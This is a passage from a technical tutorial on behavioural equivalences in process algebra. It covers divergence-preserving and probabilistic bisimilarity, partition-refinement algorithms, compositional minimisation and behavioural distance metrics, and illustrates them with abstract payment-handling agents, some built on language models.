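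This makes Ponder and Loop equal, since both may diverge before their first action. Ponder can never cancel, but an engineer cannot confirm even that in CSP's model, because a diverging process counts as able to cancel. An engineer who uses this model must first show that the agent cannot diverge, because otherwise the other results mean little.

| Equivalence | Ponder and pay.0 | Loop and 0 | Ponder and Loop |
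|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or branching bisimilarity | Equivalent | Equivalent | Different |
| Divergence-sensitive branching bisimilarity | Different | Equivalent | Different |
| Divergence-preserving branching bisimilarity | Different | Different | Different |
| CSP's failures and divergences | Different | Different | Equivalent |

### Replacing part of a recursive definition

Choice does not preserve divergence-preserving branching bisimilarity, for the usual reason, and adding the root condition from rooted branching bisimilarity fixes this. Recursion creates a further problem, which did not arise earlier because none of the contexts considered had the gap inside a recursive definition.

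The expression μX.E denotes the process that behaves as E, with X standing for the whole process. For instance, Loop is μX.τ.X. The expressions X and τ.X are divergence-preserving branching bisimilar whatever process replaces X, because one extra hidden step is not a divergence. But μX.X can do nothing, while μX.τ.X diverges because recursion repeats the hidden step forever. The root condition also excludes the pair X and τ.X, since X need not have a hidden first step to match the one in τ.X.

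Van Glabbeek, Luttik and Spaninks, in *Rooted Divergence-Preserving Branching Bisimilarity is a Congruence*, prove that the root condition is enough to make divergence-preserving branching bisimilarity a congruence for the part of CCS with 0, prefix, choice and recursion. They also prove that the rooted relation is the coarsest congruence contained in the unrooted one. An engineer can therefore compare two agents that serve customers forever by comparing a single round of each. For example, request.τ.pay.X and request.pay.X are equivalent in the rooted sense, so μX.request.τ.pay.X and μX.request.pay.X are too.

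We must show that if E and F are equivalent, then so are μX.E and μX.F. Milner's proof for strong bisimilarity takes every expression G that may contain X, and pairs the process obtained by substituting μX.E for X with the one obtained by substituting μX.F. Each step of one process has a finite derivation from the rules of CCS, and induction on that derivation shows that the other process has a matching step. An infinite run has no such derivation. It may also unfold the recursion infinitely often, taking only a few steps in each copy of E, so that the process diverges although E on its own does not. We can't match such a divergence by comparing the divergences of E and F.

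The proof therefore constructs the matching run piece by piece, tracking where each hidden step comes from. If the original run stops unfolding the recursion, the divergence condition supplies a hidden step on the other side. If the original run unfolds the recursion again, a new copy of E takes the next step. The other side may already have moved to reach the corresponding point. If it has not, the root condition ensures that F matches the step with a real hidden step. So the other side always moves, and its run never ends. Van Glabbeek and colleagues report that they could not adapt Milner's technique until they had built the root condition into it.

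The theorem does not cover parallel composition inside the recursion, as in X = request.(X ∥ pay.0), an agent that starts a new copy of itself for each request. Luttik says that extending the result to full CCS with recursion would be non-trivial.

### Choosing a treatment of divergence

The choice depends on the requirement. A safety requirement rules out something bad, such as the agent paying before a request. Any violation occurs within finitely many actions, and weakly bisimilar processes have the same observable traces. Endless planning can neither cause a violation nor hide one, so the fair reading is harmless for safety requirements.

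A requirement that something eventually happens, such as a payment after every request, needs more. The engineer can use an equivalence that preserves divergence, or prove separately that the hidden steps always end. For the separate proof, it is enough to assign each state a natural number that every hidden step reduces, such as the remaining planning budget:

Plan₀ = pay.0
Planₙ₊₁ = τ.Planₙ + pay.0

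Each Planₙ is branching bisimilar to pay.0 and can take at most n hidden steps. In a finite transition system, one can instead check for divergence by searching for a cycle of hidden steps. When neither the agent nor the specification can diverge, the ordinary branching check gives the same answer as the divergence-preserving one. If the agent needs an unbounded loop, as when it retries an unreliable tool, the payment is guaranteed only if the tool eventually answers, and the engineer has to justify that assumption from what is known about the tool.

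## Computing equivalences and reducing a system part by part

So far, each proof of equivalence has needed a person to find a relation or a line of play, but a program can do this if the system has finitely many states. Groote and de Vink recall that people first used μCRL, the predecessor of mCRL2, to construct equivalence proofs by hand, and later turned to automated analysis because it was far more efficient and could handle much larger models.

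### Splitting states into blocks

To compare an agent with its specification, the program treats the two as a single transition system and finds which states are weakly bisimilar. It starts with all the states in one group and separates them only when it finds a difference.

1. Add all weak transitions to the system.
2. Put all the states into one block.
3. Compare the states within each block. Two states stay together if, for every label, their weak transitions lead to the same blocks. Otherwise, split the block.
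4. Repeat step 3 until no block splits.

This method is known as partition refinement. As an example, take

Spec = request.(pay + cancel)
Agent = request.τ.(pay + cancel + τ.pay)

The agent plans for one step and then offers both actions, but it can take another hidden step that withdraws *cancel*. The two systems have seven states in total, counting the shared stopped state 0 once. For each state, the table lists the states it can reach by weak transitions.

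| State | Process | Hidden steps only | *request* | *pay* | *cancel* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Spec | S1 | S2 | | |
| S2 | pay + cancel | S2 | | 0 | 0 |
| A1 | Agent | A1 | A2, A3, A4 | | |
| A2 | τ.(pay + cancel + τ.pay) | A2, A3, A4 | | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | pay + cancel + τ.pay | A3, A4 | | 0 | 0 |
| A4 | pay | A4 | | 0 | |
| 0 | stopped | 0 | | | |

The blocks develop as follows.

| Round | Blocks |
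|---|---|
| Start | {S1, S2, A1, A2, A3, A4, 0} |
| 1 | {S1, A1} {S2, A2, A3} {A4} {0} |
| 2 | {S1} {A1} {S2} {A2, A3} {A4} {0} |
| 3 | No change |

In round 1, every transition leads to the same block, so states differ only in which actions they can do. In round 2, A4 has a block of its own. A2 and A3 can reach it by hidden steps and S2 cannot, so S2 goes into a different block from them. A1 can reach it by a weak *request* transition and S1 cannot, so those two separate as well. Because S1 and A1 are the starting states, the agent fails the check. A2 and A3 stay together because the planning step between them makes no difference. Merging them gives the smallest system weakly bisimilar to the agent, with four states instead of five.

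The program never separates two equivalent states, because it splits a block only when one state in it has a weak transition that another can't match. When the splitting stops, any two states in the same block can match each other's weak transitions, so the blocks form a weak bisimulation. The splitting must stop, because the number of blocks grows in every round but the last and cannot exceed the number of states.

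The rounds of refinement also correspond to rounds of the game. Kučera and Jančar, in *Equivalence-Checking on Infinite-State Systems*, let both players use weak transitions, and call two states weakly bisimilar up to i if the defender can survive i rounds. These are the states that still share a block after round i of refinement. S1 and A1 separate in round 2, and the attacker can win in two rounds by taking A1 to A4 with a *request* and then doing *cancel* from S2.

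### Why weak transitions are expensive

The seven-state example has 9 arrows but 21 weak transitions, and the gap widens with longer computations. An agent that plans for 40 steps and then pays has 41 arrows. Each of the 41 states before payment has a weak transition to itself and to every later planning state, for a total of 861. Each also has a weak *pay* transition, which brings the total to 902. With 1,000 planning steps, 1,001 arrows become 502,502 weak transitions. The number grows roughly with the square of the number of hidden steps, which is a problem for agents that compute a lot between actions.

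Running times depend on n, the number of states, and m, the number of transitions. A running time of O(mn) grows at most in proportion to m times n. *A simpler O(m log n) algorithm for branching bisimilarity* (Jansen, Groote and colleagues, 2019) cites a classic algorithm for weak bisimilarity that takes time O(n²m log n + mn^2.376). The exponent 2.376 comes from finding every pair of states connected by hidden steps.

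Branching bisimilarity makes this step unnecessary. It also compares the states in between, so the program only needs to follow hidden steps that stay inside a block, and it can do this on the original arrows.

Jan Friso Groote and Frits Vaandrager published an algorithm based on this idea in 1990. It first merges the states on each cycle of hidden steps, because they are always branching bisimilar. In the version described in *Coherent branching feature bisimulation* (2015), it then puts all the resulting states in a single block and repeatedly picks an action and a target block. It splits a block if some of its states can take that action into the target, possibly after hidden steps within the block, and others cannot.

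We only need to check a block's bottom states, those with no hidden step to another state in the same block, to tell whether the block needs splitting. With the cycles gone, every state can reach a bottom state by hidden steps inside the block, so the other states can do anything that all the bottom states can do.

In the example, splitting on *cancel* puts S2, A2 and A3 in one block and everything else in another. The hidden step from A3 to A4 now leaves A3's block, so A3 becomes a new bottom state. When a block gains a new bottom state, the program must check it again, even against actions it has already used. A2 and A3 can reach the other block by a hidden step but S2 cannot, so S2 splits off, as it did before.

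For a system with n states and m transitions, the Groote–Vaandrager algorithm takes time O(mn). The algorithm of Jansen and colleagues takes O(m log n), because the work it does to split a block is proportional to the size of the smaller part. It runs two searches in lockstep, one for the states that can reach the chosen action and one for the states that can't. The search that finishes first has found the smaller part, and the algorithm stops the other. Each time a state ends up in the smaller part, its new block is at most half the size of the old one, so in a system with a million states this can happen to each state at most 19 times.

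Coarser equivalences are no easier to compute. Jansen and colleagues note that trace equivalence and failures equivalence with hidden steps are generally PSPACE-complete, so all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. To compute weak bisimilarity, mCRL2 users commonly reduce the system by branching bisimilarity first, then add weak transitions only to the reduced system. This is safe because branching bisimilar states are always weakly bisimilar.

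Jansen and colleagues timed both algorithms in mCRL2 on more than 30 systems. The table lists five of these systems, using the test file's name where a system has no better one.

| System | States | States after reduction | Groote–Vaandrager | Jansen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1394-fin3 | 126,713,623 | 160,258 | 25 h | 0.3 h |
| 14 dining philosophers | 18,378,370 | 228,486 | 17 min | 10 min |
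| Six elevators | 6,047,527 | 1,699 | 1.0 min | 0.9 min |
| vasy_6020_19353 | 6,020,550 | 256 | 25 s | 5 s |
| vasy_69_520 | 69,754 | 69,753 | 1.5 s | 0.8 s |

Better worst-case bounds make a large difference for the first system but almost none for the elevators. The amount of reduction varies even more. About nine tenths of the transitions in vasy_6020_19353 are hidden, and it shrinks to 256 states, while vasy_69_520 has one hidden transition and loses only one state. Another test system has no hidden transitions but still shrinks from 1,112,490 states to 265, because it contains many copies of the same behaviour.

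### Minimising before composing

Even a fast algorithm needs a transition system as input, and the transition system for many components may be too large to build. Three components with 10 states each can have up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combined states, and each further component of that size multiplies the maximum by ten. This growth is called state explosion.

If each component first reduces to 3 states, the limit falls from 1,000 to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. One can do better still by minimising again along the way. Crouzen and Lang (2011), in *Smart Reduction*, describe the procedure, which they call compositional aggregation:

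1. Minimise each component.
2. Choose two or more components and compose them.
3. Hide the actions that only they take part in, and minimise the result.
4. Return to step 2 until one system is left.

Combining two of the reduced components gives at most 9 states. If these reduce to 4 after hiding, adding the last component gives at most 12, so the program never has to build the full product of up to 27 states.

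In CCS, a synchronization is already a τ, so for step 3 the engineer only has to restrict the action. In CADP, several components can synchronize on one action, so the engineer can hide it only after adding all of them to the composition. Any action used in the specification has to stay visible.

Extending the two-cell queue to a chain of 20 cells gives a system with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states. We can avoid building that system by reducing after we add each cell. Two cells reduce to a queue with 3 states, and adding a third cell gives 6 states, which reduce to 4. The largest system built on the way to 20 cells has 40 states, and the final queue has 21.

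The procedure is correct only if the equivalence is a congruence for the operators that join the components. Crouzen and Lang use a general form of parallel composition and state three conditions under which branching and weak bisimilarity are congruences for it. The composition must not synchronize a component's hidden steps with anything, rename them, or block them.

### The order of composition

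The order in which components are joined doesn't affect the final system, but it can change the size of the intermediate ones. Crouzen and Lang give an example with three small components whose full composition has 15 states. Joining the first two gives 12 states, which reduce to 6, and adding the third gives 8. Joining the first and third instead gives 19 states, more than the full composition has, and these reduce only to 17. After the final reduction, both orders give the same 7 states.

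Finding the best order for certain would require trying them all, so CADP estimates it. Its smart reduction operator favours groups of components whose composition should have many hidden transitions and few transitions that components take independently. Minimisation can remove more when there are more hidden transitions, while independent transitions multiply the number of combinations.

Sobociński and Stephens (2013), in *Reachability via Compositionality in Petri nets*, measured how the order of composition affects running time for a chain of buffer cells. They minimised by traces rather than by bisimilarity, but the procedure is otherwise similar. For 128 cells, adding one cell at a time from one end took less than a thousandth of a second, while starting from the other end took 12.6 seconds. Repeatedly halving the chain took almost 3 seconds. In the fastest order, every partial chain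 reduces to the same small automaton, so the program computes one step and reuses the result. An order with this property is worth looking for in systems with a repetitive structure, such as many copies of one agent.

### Where the procedure goes wrong

Minimising a component by weak bisimilarity may turn τ.pay into pay, which is unsafe if the component later becomes part of a choice. One remedy is to compose the parts of a choice before minimising them. Another is to minimise each part separately and check whether its starting state had a hidden step to a state in the same block. If so, putting a τ in front of the reduced part restores the root condition, by the same argument as for Hennessy's lemma.

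Minimisation also removes divergence. Merging the states on a hidden cycle turns Ponder, which may plan forever, into pay.0, so no later check for eventual payment can detect the loop. Groote and colleagues point out that this is easily fixed by adding a self-loop with a special label to every state on a hidden cycle before running the algorithm. The algorithm then keeps states that can diverge separate from states that can't.

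It is not enough to do this once at the beginning, because composition can create new loops. For example, a planner and a critic may exchange drafts without end:

(Planner ∥ Critic) \ {draft}, where Planner = draft.Planner and Critic = !draft.Critic

Neither component has a hidden step, but together they can only take hidden steps forever. The tool therefore has to preserve divergence every time it minimises. *Compositional model checking with divergence preserving branching bisimilarity is lively* (de Putter, Lang and Wijs, 2020) justifies using divergence-preserving branching bisimilarity throughout the procedure for requirements that something eventually happens.

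The last difficulty is that the separate components may together have more states than the whole system, as *Decompositional Minimisation of Monolithic Processes* (2020) warns. A component on its own has to allow for everything its partners might do, even things they never do. For example, an agent's task list that holds up to 100 tasks, with the actions *add* and *done*, has 101 states on its own. Minimisation can't merge any of them because they differ in how many times *done* can happen before the next *add*. If the only component that uses the list always waits for one task to finish before it adds another, the list never holds more than one task, and the two components together have 2 states. Composing two such lists before connecting them to the components that use them gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 states, while the complete system has 4.

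The remedy is an interface constraint, a small process that describes how the partners will behave. In this example, *add* and *done* must alternate. Restricting the task list to what this constraint allows leaves 2 states before any further composition. Garavel, Lang and Mounier (2018), in *Compositional Verification in Action*, trace this approach to work by Susanne Graf and Bernhard Steffen, and note that in some cases it reduces the complexity from exponential to linear.

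A constraint written by hand may be wrong. If the user of the list sometimes adds two tasks in a row, the reduced list lacks behaviour that the real one has, and a faulty agent might pass. The tool should therefore record every point where the constraint removed an action. Once the real partners are in place, it can check that they never attempt a removed action there. CADP can also generate constraints automatically from the other components.

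### Measurements on whole systems

*Is CADP an Applicable Formal Method?* (2021) calls compositional techniques the CADP toolbox's major asset for handling large systems. But Garavel, Lang and Mounier write that compositional verification is not used widely enough in practice, despite impressive results. They attribute this to the number of variants, which makes the field hard to learn.

*Guidelines for Producing Concise LNT Models* (Garavel, 2026) gives a recent example of minimisation with CADP. It uses a model of the consensus protocol with which the nodes of the Algorand blockchain agree on the next block. The model is written in LNT, one of CADP's modelling languages. Garavel rewrote it in four stages, from 769 lines to 250, and used CADP to check that all five versions were strongly bisimilar. The table gives the state counts for the original version and the most concise one.

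| Network | Original model | Concise model | Either, after strong minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One honest node | 1,740 | 1,723 | 558 |
| One malicious node | 3,190 | 3,130 | 840 |
| Four honest nodes | 24,230 | 20,905 | 12,059 |
| Two honest and two malicious nodes | 42,509 | 35,059 | 19,486 |

Minimisation shrinks one honest node to about a third of its size but the network of four only to about half. Garavel used strong bisimilarity, so these reductions come only from merging duplicate behaviour. Hiding some actions and using branching bisimilarity might reduce the systems further. Multiplying the sizes of the components gives only an upper limit on the size of the combined system. Four nodes with 558 states each could in principle have about 97 billion combined states, but synchronization rules out nearly all of them, so an engineer need not give up on a system merely because the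 product looks too large.

The procedure needs a system made of components, but some models are a single process. *Decomposing Monolithic Processes in a Process Algebra with Multi-actions* (2021) describes a technique for mCRL2 that splits such a process into two synchronizing parts. One test used a model of a chat room in which four users can join, leave and send messages. The two parts were small, minimisation made them smaller, and their composition had far fewer states than the original model. The technique might also help with an agent program written as one large loop.

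When the system is still too large, a person can supply the abstraction. Ishibashi and Ogata (2026), in *Combining model checking with simulation-based techniques for protocol verification*, study the alternating bit protocol and the more complex sliding window protocol, which become infeasible to check exhaustively as channel capacities or window sizes grow. They exhaustively check a much simpler protocol and then prove that it can imitate the alternating bit protocol, which can in turn imitate the sliding window protocol. Imitation in one direction is enough because they only want to show that no reachable state violates a given condition. However, someone has to find the simpler protocol and guess how its states correspond to those of the real one.

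### Infinitely many states

An agent with an unlimited task list has infinitely many states, so the checking program may never finish splitting blocks. If each weak transition leads to only finitely many states, and the program can list them, it will find any difference between two systems after finitely many rounds. But if the systems are equivalent, it may run forever without confirming it. For models as expressive as a general programming language, no algorithm can decide weak bisimilarity, even when the specification is finite. More restricted models are easier, and Kučera and Jančar survey the results known as of September 2004. If the agent's only unlimited memory is a stack, as in a program with nested procedure calls, an algorithm can decide whether it is weakly bisimilar to a given finite specification. For Petri nets, which can have unlimited counters but can't test whether a counter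 is zero, strong bisimilarity to a finite specification is decidable but weak bisimilarity is not. Engineers often limit the length of the task list, and the result then holds only for agents that stay within that limit.

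## Agents that act with probabilities

A language model normally draws its output at random from a probability distribution, so an agent built on one may handle the same request differently each time. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) argue in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that most process-algebra specifications must therefore be "reinterpreted in expectation". The theory so far can express which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. For example, one agent might pay 99 requests out of 100 and cancel the rest, while another cancels 99 and pays the rest. Both have the model request.(τ.pay + τ.cancel), so they are equivalent under every equivalence considered so far.

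Averages alone are not enough either. Suppose one agent pays each request with probability 0.9. Another decides at random, once, when it starts, whether to pay every request (probability 0.9) or none (probability 0.1). Both pay 90% of requests on average, but if the second agent refuses a customer once, it will never pay that customer. We need a theory that records probabilities and still compares states.

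### Open choices and random draws

A probabilistic automaton has states, a starting state and actions, like a labelled transition system, but its transitions lead to probability distributions over states. Its transition relation is a subset of S × Act × Disc(S), where S is the set of states, Act is the set of actions and Disc(S) is the set of probability distributions over S. A transition s –a→ μ means the system does a in state s and then moves to a state drawn from μ. A labelled transition system is the special case in which every μ gives probability 1 to a single state.

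With ⊕ for a random draw, an agent that pays nine requests in ten is

Sampler = request.(0.9 pay ⊕ 0.1 cancel)

Sampler has one *request* transition. Committed, which was request.pay + request.cancel, has two and gives no probabilities. Its choice is open: the model doesn't settle it, perhaps because it depends on timing or on a setting that the engineer doesn't know. This is nondeterminism, and one state can combine it with random draws:

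Mixed = request.(0.9 pay ⊕ 0.1 cancel) + request.(0.5 pay ⊕ 0.5 cancel)

Mixed might describe an agent that runs on either of two language models. We can only give its probability of payment as a range, from 0.5 to 0.9. Using the average, 0.7, would assume that each language model handles half the requests, and nothing in the automaton supports that assumption.

*Probabilistic Bisimulation for Parameterized Anonymity and Uniformity Verification* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes two simpler models. A Markov chain has no open choices. A Markov decision process selects an action first and then draws the next state. Probabilistic automata also allow several transitions with the same action from one state, as in Mixed.

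A scheduler resolves the open choices. *Deciding Probabilistic Automata Weak Bisimulation in Polynomial Time* (Hermanns and Turrini, 2012) defines it as a function that takes the run so far and gives each available transition a probability. If these probabilities add up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability of stopping. Once we fix a scheduler, every finite run has a definite probability. In Mixed, payment is 90% likely under a scheduler that always takes the first transition and 70% likely under one that tosses a fair coin.

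An engineer can also restrict the schedulers. In Hermanns and Turrini's example, a system sends a message over either a reliable channel or a lossy one with acknowledgements, and the scheduler chooses which. To test the worse case, the engineer allows only schedulers that choose the lossy channel and checks whether the message still arrives with probability 1.

### Matching a step with a scheduler

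Roberto Segala and Nancy Lynch extended weak bisimulation to these automata. In place of a weak transition, they use a weak combined transition. There is one from t to a distribution μ, with label a, if some scheduler that starts in t

1. stops with probability 1;
2. stops only after runs with exactly one a and otherwise hidden steps (or hidden steps alone, if a is τ);
3. stops in each state t′ with probability μ(t′).

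An equivalence relation R is a weak probabilistic bisimulation if, whenever s R t and s –a→ μ, t has a weak combined transition labelled a to a distribution that gives every equivalence class of R the same probability as μ. In the game, the attacker takes one transition and the defender answers with a scheduler.

"Combined" refers to schedulers that randomise between transitions. Hermanns and Turrini point out that the relation would not be transitive if the defender could not randomise in this way. An engineer would then be unable to chain two equivalence proofs together.

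### A hidden retry

An agent calls a payment tool that succeeds with probability 0.9 on each attempt. The agent repeats the call until it succeeds, and all the attempts are hidden:

Retry = τ.(0.9 pay ⊕ 0.1 Retry)

The probability that the first n attempts all fail is 0.1ⁿ, which is one in a thousand for three attempts and one in a million for six. The probability that the agent eventually becomes ready to pay is

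0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1² × 0.9 + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.1) = 1

We can show that Retry is equivalent to pay by putting these two states in one class and the stopped state in another. When Retry makes an attempt, both possible results are in the class of pay, so pay can match the attempt by doing nothing. When pay performs the action *pay*, the defender's scheduler keeps making attempts until one succeeds and then pays. The scheduler stops with probability 1, so the match is valid. Therefore request.Retry is equivalent to request.pay.

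The earlier agent Ponder needed a fairness assumption to guarantee payment, because its loop contains an open choice. Retry needs no such assumption, because its random draws end the loop with probability 1. The equivalence doesn't distinguish the two agents, since the defender may use a scheduler that makes Ponder pay immediately. It also doesn't measure delay. If each attempt succeeded with probability 0.001, Retry would need 1,000 attempts on average but would still be equivalent to pay.

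A program cannot try every scheduler, but it can treat probability as a flow. One unit of flow enters at the defender's state. The scheduler divides the flow among the transitions at each state, and each transition divides its share according to its distribution. In Retry, the total flow x through the looping state satisfies x = 1 + 0.1x, so x is about 1.11, and 0.9x = 1 unit arrives at pay. Hermanns and Turrini express the search for a match as linear equations and inequalities of this kind, which a program can solve in polynomial time, and they use partition refinement for the rest of the check. The only earlier algorithm for this equivalence took exponential time.

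### Hidden steps before a draw

The payment agent passed its check because a hidden step after the request made no difference. With probabilities this can fail. Compare

Flip = request.(0.5 pay ⊕ 0.5 cancel)
Think = request.τ.(0.5 pay ⊕ 0.5 cancel)

After its request, Think is in a state where it has not yet made the draw. Flip moves straight to pay or to cancel, and neither is equivalent to that undecided state. Flip therefore cannot match Think's request, so the two agents are not weakly probabilistically bisimilar. Yet a customer could only ever observe that each agent pays half the time.

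Van Glabbeek, Groote and de Vink (2025) address a similar problem in *A Complete Axiomatization of Branching Bisimilarity for a Simple Process Language*. They want to equate three processes that perform an action and end in P or Q with the same probabilities, but arrange the hidden steps and random draws differently. They report that earlier versions of probabilistic branching bisimilarity either fail to equate these processes or are not preserved by parallel composition. Their own version equates them, and they give a complete set of equations for its rooted form. They consider it the branching counterpart of an existing weak equivalence that compares distributions instead of single states. A relation of this kind is the better choice for an agent that plans and then samples its action. However, their language has no recursion, so it cannot express Retry.

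*A New Branching Bisimulation for Probabilistic Processes* (2026) goes in the opposite direction and makes more distinctions. Its main example, with payments, compares an agent that has three *request* transitions, which lead to payment with probability 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, with

M₁ = request.(0.9 pay ⊕ 0.1 cancel) + τ.M₂ + τ.(0.5 M₁ ⊕ 0.5 M₂)
M₂ = request.(0.5 pay ⊕ 0.5 cancel) + τ.M₁ + τ.(0.5 M₁ ⊕ 0.5 M₂)

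M₁ has no transition that leads to payment with probability 0.7. But it can take the hidden step that leaves it in M₁ or M₂ with equal probability, and then accept the request in either state, which gives an overall payment probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. Earlier equivalences accept this as a match. The new one requires a single matching transition from every state the hidden steps can reach, and neither M₁ nor M₂ has one. The argument for this requirement is that individual states, not collections of states, perform actions, but the preprint leaves open whether the new equivalence is more useful than the earlier ones.

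The new relation has a drawback for hidden retries, which is that it separates Retry from pay. Its rules build a match from finitely many hidden steps, but after any finite number of attempts Retry may still be retrying, and in that state it cannot pay in its next step.

### Choice again, and a race

Choice breaks these equivalences, as it did without probabilities. For example, the first attempt in Retry + cancel removes the option to cancel. Van Glabbeek and colleagues repair this with the root condition from ordinary branching bisimilarity, under which a process can't match a first step by doing nothing. With this condition added to weak probabilistic bisimilarity, Retry is interchangeable with τ.pay but not with pay. The 2026 preprint adds the same kind of condition to its finer relation and proves that the result is a congruence for every operator of its probabilistic version of CCS,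 including recursion.

The repair depends on leaving open which component moves next. Tini (2006), in *Notes on Generative Probabilistic Bisimulation*, studies the generative model, in which there are no open choices and each state has one probability distribution over all its moves, whatever their labels. When two processes run side by side, the left one moves next with a fixed probability p and the right one with probability 1 − p. Tini's example places τ.a and τ.τ.a beside a process that does b. If a is a payment and b is a supervisor's cancellation, the agents are τ.pay and τ.τ.pay. To pay before the cancellation, the first agent must make two moves in a row, which has probability p², and the second must make three, which has probability p³. If p is 1/2, these probabilities are 1/4 and 1/8.

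The number of hidden steps now affects what a customer sees. Tini proves that, for finite-state processes, strong bisimilarity is the coarsest congruence inside weak bisimilarity for prefix, this parallel composition and guarded recursion. Adding a condition on first steps to weak bisimilarity cannot make it a congruence here, because every hidden step uses a turn. In models with open choices, by contrast, the coarsest congruence for choice inside weak bisimilarity is coarser than strong bisimilarity. If agents share a processor that picks the next one at random, an engineer should therefore not remove hidden steps before analysing a race between them.

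### Equivalence is too exact

Consider two agents that differ by one percentage point:

Pay90 = request.(0.90 pay ⊕ 0.10 cancel)
Pay91 = request.(0.91 pay ⊕ 0.09 cancel)

They are not equivalent, because after the request they assign different probabilities to the class of pay. Even a difference of one in a billion would make them inequivalent. Gebler, Larsen and Tini (2016), in *Compositional bisimulation metric reasoning with Probabilistic Process Calculi*, object that the probabilities in a model usually come from measurements or from requirements that no real system meets exactly. An equivalence check then rejects almost every agent, without showing whether the error is large or small.

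Exact equality is still the right test when designers fix the probabilities, as with fair coins in a secrecy protocol. Hong and colleagues use strong probabilistic bisimilarity to verify the dining cryptographers protocol, in which people on a ring announce bits that reveal only whether an odd number of them hold a secret 1. To prove anonymity, they show that two starting states are bisimilar whenever they agree on this result and on the observer's own secret. Their method covers any number of participants at once. An LLM agent has no such exact probabilities, so we need to measure how far it is from its specification.

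### Measuring a distance

A behavioural distance assigns each pair of processes a number from 0 to 1. Gebler and colleagues use the bisimilarity metric, which is 0 exactly when the processes are strongly bisimilar. If one process can do an action that the other can't do immediately, the distance is 1, as it is between pay and cancel.

To compare two distributions, we move probability from one to the other as cheaply as possible. Moving an amount m from state s to state t costs m times the distance between s and t. This is the Kantorovich distance:

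K(d)(μ, ν) = min over ω of Σ d(s, t) · ω(s, t)

Here ω(s, t) is the amount moved from s to t, and ω must use up exactly μ and produce exactly ν. For Pay90 and Pay91, we leave 0.90 on pay and 0.09 on cancel, and move the remaining 0.01 from cancel to pay. The cost is

0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

So the distance between Pay90 and Pay91 is 0.01. The metric also multiplies the distance by a discount factor λ, at most 1, once for each step before the difference appears. With λ = 0.9, the distance would be 0.009. If a process has several transitions with the same action, we pair each with the closest transition of the other process and take the largest distance.

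This metric treats a hidden step like any other action, so pay and τ.pay are at distance 1. An engineer can avoid counting planning steps as errors by first replacing each agent with an equivalent one that has no hidden steps, if one exists, and then measuring the distance. This equivalence must be a congruence for the operators that join the agents. Otherwise, a bound on the simplified system may not hold for the real one.

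### How errors combine

For exact equivalences, congruence allows us to replace a component with an equivalent one. The corresponding property for distances limits how much the whole system changes when its components change a little.

The distance between P₁ + P₂ and Q₁ + Q₂ is at most the larger of the distances between P₁ and Q₁ and between P₂ and Q₂. This is consistent with the fact that choice does not preserve weak bisimilarity, because the metric already places pay and τ.pay at the maximum distance from each other.

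In a synchronous parallel composition, both components take every step together. If the component distances are d₁ and d₂, both less than 1, the undiscounted distance between the composed systems is at most

1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)

because the composed systems agree where both pairs of components agree. Suppose a payment needs two agents to sign it jointly. Each should always sign, but each one independently fails to with probability 0.01, so each is at distance 0.01 from its specification. The bound is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. This is also the true distance, since both agents sign with probability 0.9801. For two copies of Pay90 against two copies of Pay91, the bound is again 0.0199, but the true distance is only 0.0181, the difference between 0.91² and 0.90². Without discounting, the same bound covers components that take their steps independently.

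Gebler and colleagues also use such bounds to derive requirements for the components from a requirement on the whole system. For example, if ten agents must all sign and the joint error may be at most 0.01, each agent can have an error of about 0.001.

Repetition makes errors grow. Repeating a component n times gives a distance of up to 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ, which for d = 0.01 is 0.096 after 10 rounds and 0.63 after 100. If the repetition never ends, the bound is useless. Compare an agent that may break down after each customer with one that never does:

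Fragile = serve.(0.99 Fragile ⊕ 0.01 0)
Steady = serve.Steady

Their undiscounted distance d satisfies d = 0.99d + 0.01, so d = 1. Making breakdowns rarer doesn't reduce this distance, because an agent with any fixed nonzero chance of breaking down in each round will eventually break down with probability 1. With λ = 0.9, the distance is about 0.083, but only because later breakdowns count for less. Discounting suits a session that is likely to end soon, but not an agent that has to keep running for a year.

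Copying a process can increase error more than repeating it. Gebler and colleagues study an operator modelled on how operating systems fork a process into two. After k levels of forking there are 2ᵏ copies, and in their example the final action needs all of them. If each copy fails with probability 0.0001, ten levels increase a distance of 0.0001 to 1 − 0.9999¹⁰²⁴, or about 0.097. Each further level nearly doubles a small error, so no fixed factor limits the growth for every agent. *Fixed-point Characterization of Compositionality Properties of Probabilistic Processes Combinators* (2014) gives a general condition that limits how many times an operator may replicate its components if a given bound is to hold. An agent whose sub-agents can create further sub-agents needs such a limit.

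### Error per step

A distance between agents can limit the error in each step instead of adding up errors over a whole run. *Computing Distinguishing Formulae for Threshold-Based Behavioural Distances* (Forster, Schröder and colleagues, 2026) studies such distances. An ε-bisimulation works like a probabilistic bisimulation but lets probabilities differ by up to ε. The distance between two states is the smallest ε for which an ε-bisimulation relates them, or the limit these values approach if there is no smallest one.

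For Pay90 and Pay91 this distance is again 0.01. Relating only Fragile and Steady gives an ε-bisimulation with ε = 0.01, because their probabilities of continuing differ by 0.01 in each round. The distance between them is therefore at most 0.01, whereas the undiscounted Kantorovich distance was 1. A small ε means that an agent rarely departs from its specification at any one step, but errors may still be likely over a long run. For a payment agent that works all day, the engineer probably needs to know about the long run as well.

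If two states are further apart than a chosen ε, the algorithm of Forster and colleagues produces a logical formula that demonstrates the difference. For Markov chains, it runs in polynomial time. If an agent fails the check, an engineer can use the formula to find the behaviour responsible, just as they would use the attacker's winning moves when an exact check fails.

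## What equivalence with a specification establishes

Engineers compare an agent with a specification because the specification is easier to inspect. If the specification never allows payment before a request, they want to conclude that the agent never pays before one. Whether that conclusion is valid depends on the requirement and the equivalence used. For bisimilarity, a logic characterizes exactly which requirements carry over from the specification to the agent.

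### Requirements that weak bisimilarity preserves

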